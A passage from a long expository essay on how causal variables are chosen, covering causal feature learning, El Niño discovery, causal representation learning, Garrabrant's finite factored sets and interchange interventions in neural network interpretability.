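P(T | do(i)) = P(T | do(j)).

A large-scale variable is then the question of which group an input is in.

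In *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) gives the example of a brain cell that sometimes fires when a person sees a black-and-white picture. Suppose a tree is nearby half the time. The tree always puts a vertical bar in the picture, and it also makes the cell more likely to fire through something other than the bar, perhaps its smell. Half the pictures also contain a horizontal bar, independently of the tree, and seeing this bar makes the cell more likely to fire.

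| Bars in the picture | Chance of firing when the picture occurs naturally | Chance of firing when an experimenter shows the picture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| horizontal | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| both | 1 | 5/6 |

When an experimenter chooses the picture, a tree is still nearby half the time, whatever the picture contains. The chance of firing is therefore the average of 0 and 1/3 without a horizontal bar, and the average of 2/3 and 1 with one.

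The pictures form four observational groups but only two causal groups, those with a horizontal bar and those without. Vertical bars help predict whether the cell will fire, but adding one to a picture doesn't affect whether it fires.

Sometimes the outcome is as detailed as the input, for example a recording of a hundred brain cells. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the method to group outcomes too. Two outcomes are in the same group if they are equally likely after every input.

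### From observational groups to causal groups

We can get the causal groups in the table by merging the observational groups "none" with "vertical" and "horizontal" with "both". According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, such merging is almost always possible. Suppose we fix which inputs have the same effect on the outcome, and which inputs are equally likely whatever the hidden causes are. Among all models that fit this description, those in which an observational group contains inputs with different effects have measure zero.

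This could greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels, too many to test. But once researchers have used observational data to sort the pictures into four groups, they need to test only one from each group, showing it often enough to estimate the chance of firing.

The theorem has exceptions. Suppose the tree and the horizontal bar each raised the chance of firing by 1/2. The chance of firing would then be 1/2 for all pictures with just one bar, so they would form a single observational group. But in an experiment, the chance would be 1/4 for a vertical bar and 3/4 for a horizontal one. The theorem rules out such cases as coincidences, just as faithfulness rules out effects that cancel, and it has the same weakness. If the two effects were only nearly equal, it could take a huge sample to tell the groups apart.

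The theorem also requires that the variables be discrete and that the outcome not affect the input. When Chalupka wrote, there was no version for continuous variables such as temperature.

A less obvious condition is that inputs with equal effects exist. The 2014 paper fixed only the observational groups, which isn't enough, as the smoking example shows. If smoking and disease are uncorrelated, heavy and light smokers are in the same observational group. The models with no correlation form the surface b = −ac. Smoking is harmless only where b = 0, which is two lines on that surface, so the models with harmless smoking have measure zero among those with no correlation. Chalupka thanks the philosopher Jiji Zhang for finding an error in an earlier version, and the corrected theorem takes the causal groups as given.

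By the usual measure, exactly equal effects are also a coincidence. Chalupka accepts this and assumes that nature contains large-scale causes. The theorem therefore can't show that such causes exist, though it helps us find them if they do. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) uses the same measure-zero argument to extend the theorem, so it has the same limitation.

If the groups are right, they avoid the problem with total cholesterol. In the first cholesterol example, each combination of HDL and LDL had a different risk, so the method would keep all four separate. In the second, it would merge the two combinations with equal risks and arrive at total cholesterol by itself.

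Chalupka also tested whether a computer could use such groups to change an outcome. In a simulation of the brain-cell example, a neural network searched for the smallest change to a picture that would move it into the other causal group. At first, nearly 40% of its changes had no effect on the simulated cell. After twenty rounds of trying changes and learning from the results, that fell to about 6%, and the network mostly left the vertical bars unchanged.

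### Winds and sea temperatures

El Niño is a warming of the eastern Pacific that returns every three to seven years. Winds from the east normally push surface water away from South America, and cold water rises to replace it. During El Niño the winds weaken, less cold water rises and the sea gets warmer. La Niña is the opposite. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines both by the three-month average temperature of one region of the Pacific, which has to be more than 0.5°C above normal for El Niño or more than 0.5°C below normal for La Niña.

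Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, reasoned that if these states are more than conventions, an algorithm should be able to find them without the definition. They used 13,140 maps of east–west wind over the equatorial Pacific and as many maps of sea temperature, one of each for every day from 1979 to 2014. Each map contains 495 weekly averages. The algorithm had three steps:

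1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map for the same week.
2. Put wind maps in the same group if they lead to similar predictions.
3. For each temperature map, estimate how common similar maps are with each group of winds, and group the temperature maps by the results.

The second step is a shortcut, because two wind maps could lead to the same average temperatures but different distributions around those averages. The researchers set the number of groups at four for each kind of map, then named the groups. For each wind group, the table gives the share of weeks that fell in each temperature group.

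| Unusual feature of the wind | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from the east along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| from the west along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| from the east, north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| from the east, south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The names "El Niño" and "La Niña" fit their groups fairly well. In about 75% of the weeks in the El Niño group, the region used in the official definition was more than 0.5°C warmer than usual for the time of year. In about 85% of the weeks in the La Niña group, it was more than 0.5°C colder. These figures don't show how many El Niño weeks ended up in other groups. El Niño also occurred only with unusually westerly winds, as climate scientists would expect.

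Ordinary clustering, which groups temperature maps by how similar they look, did worse even with up to 16 groups. When Chalupka and colleagues shuffled the weeks so that winds and temperatures were no longer related, no temperature group matched El Niño or La Niña. These two states therefore seem to stand out because of their relation to the wind, and not just because of how they look on a map.

None of this shows that the winds cause El Niño. The data are observational, and the seasons affect both wind and water. Warm water also changes the air pressure and therefore the wind, and comparing maps from the same week can't separate the wind's effect on the water from the water's effect on the wind. Chalupka and colleagues warn about this feedback and note that they proved their theorem only for systems without it. They also write that two wind maps in the same group are guaranteed to have the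 same effect on sea temperature, but that doesn't follow. They suggest testing the groups in a detailed climate model, where researchers could switch the wind from one state to another and see whether El Niño becomes more likely.

There is also less data than the number of maps suggests. Consecutive weekly averages overlap, and 36 years contain only about five to twelve El Niños. A climate model filled in the maps for times and places without measurements. The researchers also chose the region, the number of groups and which maps to treat as the input, so the result depended partly on their choices.

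### Hidden variables behind the measurements

Causal feature learning defines variables by their relation to a chosen outcome. Causal representation learning instead assumes that the causal variables Z already exist and that we see only measurements X = g(Z), where g is an unknown function. If a camera films the two particles from the earlier example, the brightness of each pixel depends on both positions, and we want to recover the positions from the pixels.

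In general, this is impossible, because independence can single out the positions among linear mixtures but not among nonlinear ones. Suppose we convert each position to a scale on which it is normally distributed with variance 1, take the sum and difference of the two converted numbers, divide both by √2, and convert the results back to the original scales. The two new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the positions, but each depends on both particles. With a different g, they would produce the same film.

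Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for two or more independent hidden variables. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that two models fit the same data, and a method that separates the variables of one must mix up those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that unlimited data would not help, and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained similar results in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from nonlinear mixtures. The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the true variables. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state which structure they rely on.

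Recording the same system in several environments provides one kind of structure. If the first particles are more spread out in a second film, the positions remain independent but their sum and difference become correlated, as in the earlier example. If we assume the true variables are independent in both films, we can reject the sum and difference. More environments can rule out more alternatives.

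Hidden variables that affect one another are harder to recover. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow environments to change several variables at once, and the researcher need not know which ones. The function g can be any smooth function that loses no information. They assume faithfulness and that each hidden variable equals a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. Under these assumptions, the data determine the whole causal graph if the environments differ in enough ways.

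Their proof starts with a variable that has no effects on the others. If Z is such a variable, the logarithm of the joint density contains Z only in the term

−(Z − f(causes of Z))² / 2σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second derivative with respect to Z is therefore constant. For a variable that does affect others, it usually isn't constant when the relations are curved. Having found Z, we can identify its direct causes as the variables on which it still depends when all the others are held fixed. We can then remove Z and repeat the procedure.

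Even then, we don't recover every variable exactly. If the hidden variables are wind and temperature, and wind affects temperature, we can recover the correct graph, and wind up to a change of scale, but what we take to be temperature may be a mixture of temperature and wind. The theorem also requires many environments: at least eight for two linked hidden variables, and more as the number of variables and links grows. Ng and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated data.

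In linear systems, far fewer environments can be enough. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, study interventions that cut several hidden variables off from their usual causes at once. If each intervention changed only one variable, researchers would need about as many interventions as variables. Lee and colleagues require only that, for any two variables, each is changed in some environment where the other is not. Ten environments can meet this condition for up to 252 variables, because there are 252 ways to choose five environments out of ten, and each variable can be changed in a different set of five. The method also needs one more environment without interventions.

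The data then determine the graph, the hidden variables (except for their scale and labels) and which variables each intervention changed. Lee and colleagues don't assume faithfulness, and they give error bounds for finite samples, which they say only one earlier paper had done. But they need records at two levels of background noise, and the noise in each variable must change by a different ratio between the two. It is hard to see how researchers could check this for variables they can't observe.

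Ng and colleagues note that the different environments can also come from a time series whose behaviour changes, so a long climate record might supply several. Knowing the order of events is not enough by itself, because the mechanisms have to change in suitable ways. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) notes that researchers can usually identify hidden variables only up to an equivalence class, which depends on the interventions available.

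### Red or scarlet?

People usually explain the weather with large-scale variables like El Niño rather than hundreds of separate temperatures. Woodward's theory of causation seemed to justify this preference. It defines causes by what happens under interventions, and Woodward adds that a good explanation names a cause "proportional" to its effect, meaning just specific enough to bring the effect about. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that this requirement does not favour large-scale variables.

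A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet card and pecks. Woodward thinks that "the card was red" explains the peck better than "the card was scarlet", because any other shade of red would also have made it peck. But on Woodward's account, a variable needs only two values, so Franklin-Hall proposes one with the values "scarlet" and "cyan". Changing the card from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back restarts it, so this variable is as proportional as "red or not red".

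Woodward could exclude "scarlet or cyan" by requiring the values to cover every possibility, but this requirement would also favour a variable that no scientist would use to explain the pecking. The pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain, so a variable with the values "red card, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more possibilities than "red or not red".

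Woodward's preference for stable relationships counts against the long variable, which depends on more background conditions. For example, a red card works only if there is light, and food may work only if its smell reaches the pigeon. But we can include these conditions in the variable itself, as in "a red card in good light, or food with enough air circulation, or ...". The resulting variable is proportional, covers every possibility and is perfectly stable, but we learn little more from it than that the pigeon was in a situation where it would peck. Franklin-Hall concludes that the theory needs a further restriction on variables. It might allow only variables that correspond to natural divisions in the world, or favour variables that people can control.

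Causal feature learning suggests the best reply. If the inputs are cards of every colour and the outcome is whether the pigeon pecks, the coarsest grouping that preserves every effect is "red or not red". "Scarlet or cyan" leaves out most of the cards, and tickling is not one of the inputs. Chalupka proves that causal groups are the coarsest ones that preserve all the effects, and stresses that they depend on the task. For example, the Pacific winds might fall into different groups if the outcome were average US income instead of sea temperature.

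However, someone still has to choose the inputs and the outcome. If the inputs include everything that could happen to a pigeon, the method produces Franklin-Hall's long variable, because it groups all situations with the same chance of pecking. A more detailed outcome would help, since a brain scan could distinguish a red card from tickling. But a good enough scan might also distinguish scarlet from crimson, which would split "red" into shades. The reply therefore gives a trainer who works with coloured cards a good reason to prefer "red", but it doesn't show that "red" is the best explanation for everyone.

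## Two bits: inference without given variables

Discovery algorithms start from a table with named columns, and even causal feature learning needs someone to choose the inputs and the outcome. In *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant tries to infer causes without being given the variables. Garrabrant admires Pearl's theory but thinks it is "kind of cheating" to present it as inferring causes from statistics. People usually say that, given a collection of variables and their joint probabilities, the theory can often infer which ones cause which. Garrabrant objects that a lot of the work is already done once the variables are given, because someone has decided how to divide the world into them. The inference relies on that decision as well as on the data.

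Causal graphs handle variables badly when some are functions of others, as total cholesterol is a function of HDL and LDL. This makes it hard to avoid choosing variables by running Pearl's methods on every variable that anyone could define on the same data, because many of them would be related in this way. Garrabrant therefore replaces the graphs with a different mathematical object. His paper from later the same year, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, gives the full theory. Rohin Shah, who summarised it in a newsletter, compares the aim with deep learning, where a neural network learns which features of its data matter, so nobody has to specify them by hand.

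### Questions, factors and histories

Suppose every record is one of four possibilities, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. A variable sorts the possibilities into groups that share an answer. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. Three partitions sort these four possibilities into two pairs:

- X, the first digit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}
- Y, the second digit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}
- Z, whether the digits differ: {00, 11} and {01, 10}

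Z is 1 if exactly one of X and Y is 1. This operation is called "exclusive or", written Z = X XOR Y. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so Y = X XOR Z is just as true. Z looks like the derived variable because the possibilities are labelled by X and Y. Someone who had labelled them by X and Z would think Y was derived.

A factorization is a set of partitions with the property that if we pick one group from each, exactly one possibility belongs to all the groups we picked. X and Y together form a factorization, since the two digits pick out a single label. So do X and Z, and so do Y and Z. The only other factorization of this set is a single partition that puts each possibility in a group of its own. A set with a factorization is a factored set, and the partitions in the factorization are its factors. (The number of factorizations grows quickly. A set of six possibilities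 has 61 and a set of eight has 1,681, but a set with a prime number of possibilities has only one.)

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant describes the factors as roughly independent sources of randomness, from which everything else follows. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that always fixes its answer. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X is {X}, the history of Z is {Z}, and the history of Y is {X, Z}, because we need both to work out Y. Garrabrant uses histories to define two relations:

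- One variable is *before* another if its history is part of the other's history, and *strictly before* if the other's history also contains something more.
- Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common.

In Conway's Game of Life, "before" agrees with the order of events in time. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its own present state and those of its eight neighbours. Let the factors be the states of the cells at the start. The history of a cell after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps a block of 25. A cell is strictly before every later cell it is close enough to affect, because its block lies inside the later cell's block. Two cells that are far enough apart are orthogonal, because their histories have no starting cells in common.

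None of these definitions uses probability. What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem connects them to it by showing that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent of one another. The theorem also covers conditional independence, but histories then need a more careful definition, because learning something can link factors that were separate. For example, if the factors are two coins and we learn that they match, we can infer how the second landed from how the first did. The history of the first coin given the match therefore contains both coins.

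### A copy with errors

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3, Z is independently 1 with probability 0.2, and Y = X XOR Z, so Y equals X 80% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know how X and Y were generated sees only the share of each pair of values, with X written first: 0.56 for 00, 0.14 for 01, 0.06 for 10 and 0.24 for 11.

X and Y are dependent, since Y is 1 in 80% of the cases where X is 1 and in 20% of those where X is 0. Independence tests on these two variables alone can't reveal anything more. Garrabrant proposes testing next whether X is independent of X XOR Y. This is easy to check, because two yes-or-no variables are independent exactly when the two products of diagonally opposite entries in their two-by-two table are equal.

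| Variables | One pair of corners | Other pair of corners | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.56 × 0.24 = 0.1344 | 0.14 × 0.06 = 0.0084 | no |
| X and Z | 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.0336 | 0.14 × 0.24 = 0.0336 | yes |
| Y and Z | 0.56 × 0.14 = 0.0784 | 0.06 × 0.24 = 0.0144 | no |

We assume that the independence of X and Z means they are orthogonal, and write H(X), H(Y) and H(Z) for the histories of X, Y and Z. The proof that X comes before Y has four steps.

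1. H(X) and H(Z) have no factor in common.
2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). None is in H(Z), so all of H(X) is in H(Y), and X is before Y.
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same argument all of H(Z) is in H(Y).
4. Z is not constant, so H(Z) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

By symmetry, Z is also strictly before Y. The proof works for any number of factors, including ones that the researcher can't observe. Garrabrant allows a model to distinguish more possibilities than the data do, just as HDL and LDL had four combinations but total cholesterol had only three levels. In a more formal series of posts, also called *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant checks that at least one model fits, the one with X and Z as its factors. If no model fitted, the conclusion would be true only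 because there would be no models for it to apply to.

The same posts add a third bit, W, that depends on Y. For instance, W might be 1 with probability 0.9 if Y is 1, and with probability 0.2 if Y is 0. X and Z are then both dependent on W, but independent of it given Y, and Garrabrant proves that X is before Y and Y is before W. This is the order of the chain X → Y → W, which independence tests on X, Y and W alone could not distinguish from the reverse chain. Y is now the centre of something like a Y structure, with Z in the place of the sprinkler. The researcher can compute Z from the existing columns, whereas the sprinkler needed its own column in the pavement log.

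The PC algorithm can't use this trick. Given all four variables, it would find that Y is independent of W given X and Z, because X and Z determine Y. It would delete the link between Y and W and leave W unconnected, even though W depends on each of the other three.

Garrabrant also applies the inference to the puzzle about "grue". In this example, symbols are either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with number and colour chosen independently. A symbol is "grue" if it is either green and 0 or blue and 1. Colour can be defined from grue and number just as grue can be defined from colour and number, but the frequencies may not be symmetrical. If colour and number are independent of each other but neither is independent of grue, then both come before grue. Garrabrant hopes that this makes precise the idea that colour is a more basic concept than grue.

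This doesn't solve Goodman's original puzzle, in which the definition of "grue" depends on a date. Everything in our records up to that date has already been examined, so "green" and "grue" have the same value in every record, and no statistics can distinguish them.

### Fair bits and unequal errors

If X is a fair coin and Y still copies it with 20% errors, the shares become 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Y is then also 1 half the time, and Z is independent of both X and Y. By the argument above, X is strictly before Y and Y is strictly before X, which is impossible. No factored set fits, because every factor in H(Z) would have to be in H(X) or H(Y), but H(Z) can't share a factor with either. The same contradiction arises whenever X and Y are each 1 half the time, unless they always match or always differ.

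In such a case, at least one of the independences must be a coincidence, so the theory needs an assumption much like faithfulness. The fundamental theorem doesn't supply it, because the theorem is about variables that are independent in *every* distribution over the factors, and a researcher has only one distribution. In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption in the usual way, by proving that if an independence holds under all small changes in the factors' probabilities, it holds for every choice of probabilities. Some small change in those probabilities will therefore break any independence that isn't built into the factors.

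The paper illustrates this with two fair coins, each of which is independent of whether the two match. If the first coin lands on one side 51% of the time, the second coin is no longer independent of the match, though the first still is. (The paper mistakenly names the first coin as the dependent one.) The two coins remain independent of each other whatever their biases.

Near-coincidences are a problem here too. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.49 and Y has 20% errors, as before. The order is now identifiable in principle, but detecting that Y depends on Z takes about 31,000 records, by the formula from the smoking example. If the probability is 0.499, it takes about three million.

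People sometimes create these coincidences on purpose, as when they encrypt a message by XORing its bits with a key of fair random bits. The result is computed from the message but is statistically independent of it, which is the point of encryption. Garrabrant and colleagues use this example to explain that their notion of independence depends on whether two variables share a source of randomness, rather than on whether one gives information about the other, as statistical independence does. A researcher who saw only the frequencies could not distinguish the two.

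When the bits aren't fair, the problem is usually different, because the rule yields no conclusion. X is independent of Z only if Y is wrong equally often when X is 0 and when X is 1. If X is whether a patient has a disease and Y is the result of a test, the false positive rate among healthy patients would have to equal the false negative rate among ill ones, which is true of few medical tests. If the rates were 20% and 15%, X would depend on Z and the argument wouldn't apply.

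The condition is special because four shares that add up to 1 leave three numbers free, while two independent flips have only two. The distributions to which the rule applies therefore form a surface inside a solid, like the exact cancellations in the smoking example. If a researcher finds a distribution on this surface, the equality needs an explanation, and a separate source of errors is a good one. Another possibility is that Y comes first and is 1 with probability 0.38, and X is then 1 with probability 0.097 if Y is 0 and 0.632 if Y is 1. This produces the same four shares, up to rounding. The theory excludes this possibility because its three probabilities would have to fit together by luck to produce the equality.

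This is nearly the same reasoning as in the additive noise method. XOR is addition with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. For two dependent bits, "X is independent of X XOR Y" therefore means exactly that Y is X, or its opposite, plus noise that is independent of X. Ordinary addition would make the method useless here, because X = 1 and noise of 1 would give 2. If the bits are fair, the model fits in both directions, as it does for straight lines with normal noise. Garrabrant adds a derivation that doesn't begin by assuming additive noise or ruling out hidden factors, and that extends to other patterns of independence. But its conclusion is weaker, because "before" does not mean "causes". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Lee and Spekkens had published a discovery method for two binary variables in 2017 that uses independences between functions of the variables.

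The theory also requires the researcher to decide which possibilities to distinguish, although their labels no longer matter. Calling the four possibilities a, b, c and d would give the same result. The theory covers only finite sets, so to use the weather stations we would first have to round the numbers, for example to "above or below 500 metres" and "above or below 8 degrees". Moving either cut-off changes the shares and will usually destroy any exact equality among them. If a log merges 01 and 10 into "mixed", we cannot always recover X from it. Garrabrant acknowledges that Pearl's methods can infer some orderings that factored sets cannot, but attributes this to the extra assumptions Pearl makes about variables.

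There is also no practical algorithm of the kind that exists for graphs. Models can have any number of factors, and in 2021 Garrabrant knew of no limit on how large a model one would have to consider before ruling out an ordering, so it was unclear whether a computer could always settle the question even for a small set.

### Does "before" mean anything causal?

Suppose a switch is on 30% of the time. A lamp always matches the switch, and a bell matches it 80% of the time and does the opposite 20% of the time. A log of the lamp and the bell contains the same four shares as the example, so by the exclusive-or rule the lamp comes before the bell. But removing the bulb would not affect the bell, because the switch is a common cause of both. The rule's result means that every source of randomness in the lamp also affects the bell.

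Readers of Garrabrant's talk raised a similar objection. One of them, cousin_it, gave an example in which Alice knows the numbers in three envelopes and Bob knows the numbers in ten, including Alice's three. They might have looked separately, Alice might have told Bob about her three, or Bob might have looked into all ten and told Alice about three. In every case, the history of Alice's knowledge is three envelopes and the history of Bob's is ten, so Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's. cousin_it concluded that "before" means something closer to "depends on fewer basic facts".

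Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, partly agreed but replied that the stories assume nobody misreads a number. If Alice might misread one, what she thinks is distinct from what the envelopes contain, and her misreading is a separate factor. If every reading and every report can go wrong independently of the others, the three stories can be told apart.

| What happened | If mistakes are impossible | If mistakes are possible |
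|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob look separately | Alice is before Bob | neither is before the other |
| Alice tells Bob | Alice is before Bob | Alice is before Bob |
| Bob tells Alice | Alice is before Bob | neither is before the other |

In the last story, Bob's reading of the three envelopes comes before Alice's beliefs about them, which is the right order. Bob's knowledge as a whole does not come before her beliefs, because Alice never learns about the other seven envelopes.

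So the definition gives sensible results once the possibilities include the ways things can go wrong. In the lamp example, too, if the bulb sometimes fails, the failure is a factor in the lamp's history but not in the bell's, so the lamp is no longer before the bell. But if the bulb fails on only 1% of the occasions when the switch is on, it would take over 900,000 records to detect that the lamp is not quite independent of whether the lamp and bell differ. If the bulb has never failed, the records can't reveal that it could, and only someone who knows about bulbs would think to include the possibility.

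Garrabrant's deeper answer is that a variable is nothing more than its information, a view called "variable non-realism" in the interview with Filan. If X and X′ are perfect copies, it makes no sense to ask whether Y responds to X or to X′, so we shouldn't ask whether the bell is wired to the switch or to the lamp. In Pearl's theory that is a good question, because an intervention could separate the switch from the lamp. Christiano agrees with Garrabrant because he thinks decisions shouldn't depend on what happens in obviously impossible worlds. If the two can be separated after all, we can start from a larger set that includes that possibility.

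Treating two variables that have always agreed as one matters little for summarising records, since the records show no difference between them. It matters more for predicting interventions, because an experimenter often does something that has never happened before. If the two variables then differ, a theory that treats them as one will miss the difference.

The order given by "before" can differ from the order in time. Garrabrant mentions an example in reply to the worry that a reversible system has no special starting point. A machine has two cells, and at each step the first stays the same while the second becomes the XOR of the two. If the cells start as X and Z, the second cell alternates between Z and Y, because applying XOR twice undoes it. With the biased probabilities above, X and Z are independent and X and Y are not, so the starting state is special. But after two steps the second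 cell contains Z again, and this Z is still "before" Y even though it appears later in time. Garrabrant accepts this because the later Z and the original Z carry the same information and are therefore one variable.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y, Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign," but offered some suggestions. Anything orthogonal to Y must also be orthogonal to X, so whatever is no use for learning about Y is no use for learning about X. Also, any causal graph that contains both variables and has no deterministic relations or coincidental independences has a path of arrows from X to Y. The lamp and the bell are consistent with this, because their simplest graph is lamp → bell, and adding the switch would add a deterministic relation.

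### Variables at several levels

In the 2024 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theory in more familiar terms and compare it with causal graphs. They define a factored space as all combinations of the values of some background variables. Every other variable is a function of these. They replace "orthogonal" with "structurally independent" and call the ordering by histories "structural time".

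Any causal graph can be turned into such a space without losing its independences. In the graph rain → wet ← sprinkler, the rain and the sprinkler get one factor each. Wetness gets four, each determining whether the pavement would be wet under one combination of rain and sprinkler. The history of rain is then its one factor, and the history of wetness is all six. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one variable in a graph is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

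Translating a factored space into a causal graph often fails. Suppose we have a list of measurements, their average, and an outcome that depends on the average plus some noise. Once we know either the list or the average, the other adds no information about the outcome. In a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the outcome is independent of the list and the average together, which is false. So no graph has exactly the right independences, but a factored space can have them.

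This matters when we describe a system at different levels of detail. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, so a graph containing both would have the same difficulty. Researchers such as Rubenstein and Beckers avoid it by keeping a detailed model and a coarse one and translating between them. A single factored space can hold both kinds of variable and express independences between them. A coarse variable is never later than the detailed one we compute it from, because whatever fixes the detailed variable also fixes the coarse one.

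Garrabrant had wanted a theory with this property for some years. In the interview, Filan gives the example of a Go player who chooses a move by predicting its results. The prediction affects the move, the move affects the results, and if the prediction is a summary of the results, the arrows seem to form a loop. Garrabrant suggests treating the prediction as a coarse version of what will happen. The prediction can then come before the move, while the full results come after it. Filan objects that predictions are often wrong, so they aren't functions of what happens. Garrabrant agrees but says a simplified model may still treat them that way.

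Neither structural independence nor structural time determines the effect of setting a variable. In the two-bit example, someone can make Y equal to 1 by changing X or by changing Z, and the theory provides no general reason to prefer either. In Pearl's graph X → Y, an intervention on Y by definition does not change X. Garrabrant has proposed that a change to a variable is fully well defined only if the variable's value determines every factor in its history. X and Z meet this condition, but Y does not. A weaker version requires only that, once we know the variable's value, the remaining details do not affect the outcome of interest. When the outcome is heart disease, total cholesterol meets the weaker condition in the second cholesterol example but not in the first.

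## A neural network: choosing variables inside a model

Researchers can measure everything in an artificial neural network and experiment on it freely, whereas in most of the earlier cases at least one of these was impossible. The network is a calculation on a computer, so they can read every number in it, change any of them and rerun it on the same input as often as they like. Nothing outside the calculation affects the result, so there are no hidden common causes.

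But the numbers have no labels, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability still have to choose variables. They try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a simpler algorithm inside it.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The outcome is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

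The most obvious variables are individual neurons. Another option is directions, which are weighted sums of the activations in a layer. If two neurons held the positions of the two particles, C and D would be directions. Researchers can also use learned features. They find these by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time.

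The main argument for learned features, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In a toy version from *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The same essay says that learning features disappointed people because different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that supposedly meant "God" could activate on text unrelated to religion.

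*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of the two particles' positions and another holds their difference. Each neuron responds to both particles, even though there are enough neurons for each position to have its own.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact about the input from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information. But this result is observational, and later layers may not use the information.

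Consider a small network that adds three positive numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It has one layer of three neurons between input and output:

N₁ = a + b,

N₂ = c,

N₃ = a,

output = N₁ + N₂.

A probe can read *a* from N₃ perfectly, and can compute *b* as N₁ − N₃. But N₃ has no effect on the output, so the network would still add correctly if we set N₃ to a million.

Something similar can happen in real networks. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that when researchers deleted neurons that responded to one kind of picture, such as cats, the network's performance hardly changed. But deletion can mislead. If two neurons hold the same information and either is enough, deleting one makes no difference, even though deleting both would.

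### Copying a value from one run to another

An interchange intervention is a more informative experiment. It can test, for example, the proposal that the small network first adds *a* and *b*, and then adds *c*.

1. Run the network on the numbers 2, 1 and 4. The neurons are 3, 4 and 2, and the output is 7.
2. Run it on 4, 6 and 7. The neurons are 10, 7 and 4, and the output is 17.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the value of N₁ with the 10 from the second run. The output is 10 + 4 = 14.
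4. Work out what the proposed algorithm predicts. It takes *a* + *b* from the second run and *c* from the first, which gives 10 + 4 = 14.

The results agree. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and call the share of agreements the interchange intervention accuracy. The test applies the condition for a valid summary from the cholesterol example: intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening. Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs would not be enough, because every correct way of adding three numbers gives the same total.

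Suppose someone else proposes that the network adds *b* and *c* first, then *a*. This algorithm predicts an output of 13 + 2 = 15. Whichever neurons we copy from the second run, the output is 7, 10, 14 or 17, so the proposal fails.

It succeeds if we allow directions as variables. We can describe the layer by *b* + *c*, *a* and *c* instead of by the three neurons, since *b* + *c* = N₁ + N₂ − N₃. If we copy *b* + *c* = 13 from the second run and keep *a* = 2 and *c* = 4 from the first, *b* must be 9. The neurons are then 11, 4 and 2, and the output is 15, as predicted. The output matches the prediction for every other pair of inputs too.

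With nonlinear variables, even a ridiculous algorithm passes. Suppose we propose that the network multiplies *a* by *b*, divides the product by *a* to recover *b*, and then adds all three numbers. We describe the layer by *ab*, *a* and *c*. If we copy *ab* = 24 and keep *a* = 2 and *c* = 4, then *b* becomes 12, the neurons are 14, 4 and 2, and the output is 18. The algorithm also predicts 2 + 24/2 + 4 = 18. The network and the algorithm again always agree, although the network never multiplies *a* by *b*.

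| Proposed first step | Predicted output | Using single neurons | Using weighted sums | Using any reversible mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 14 | fits | fits | fits |
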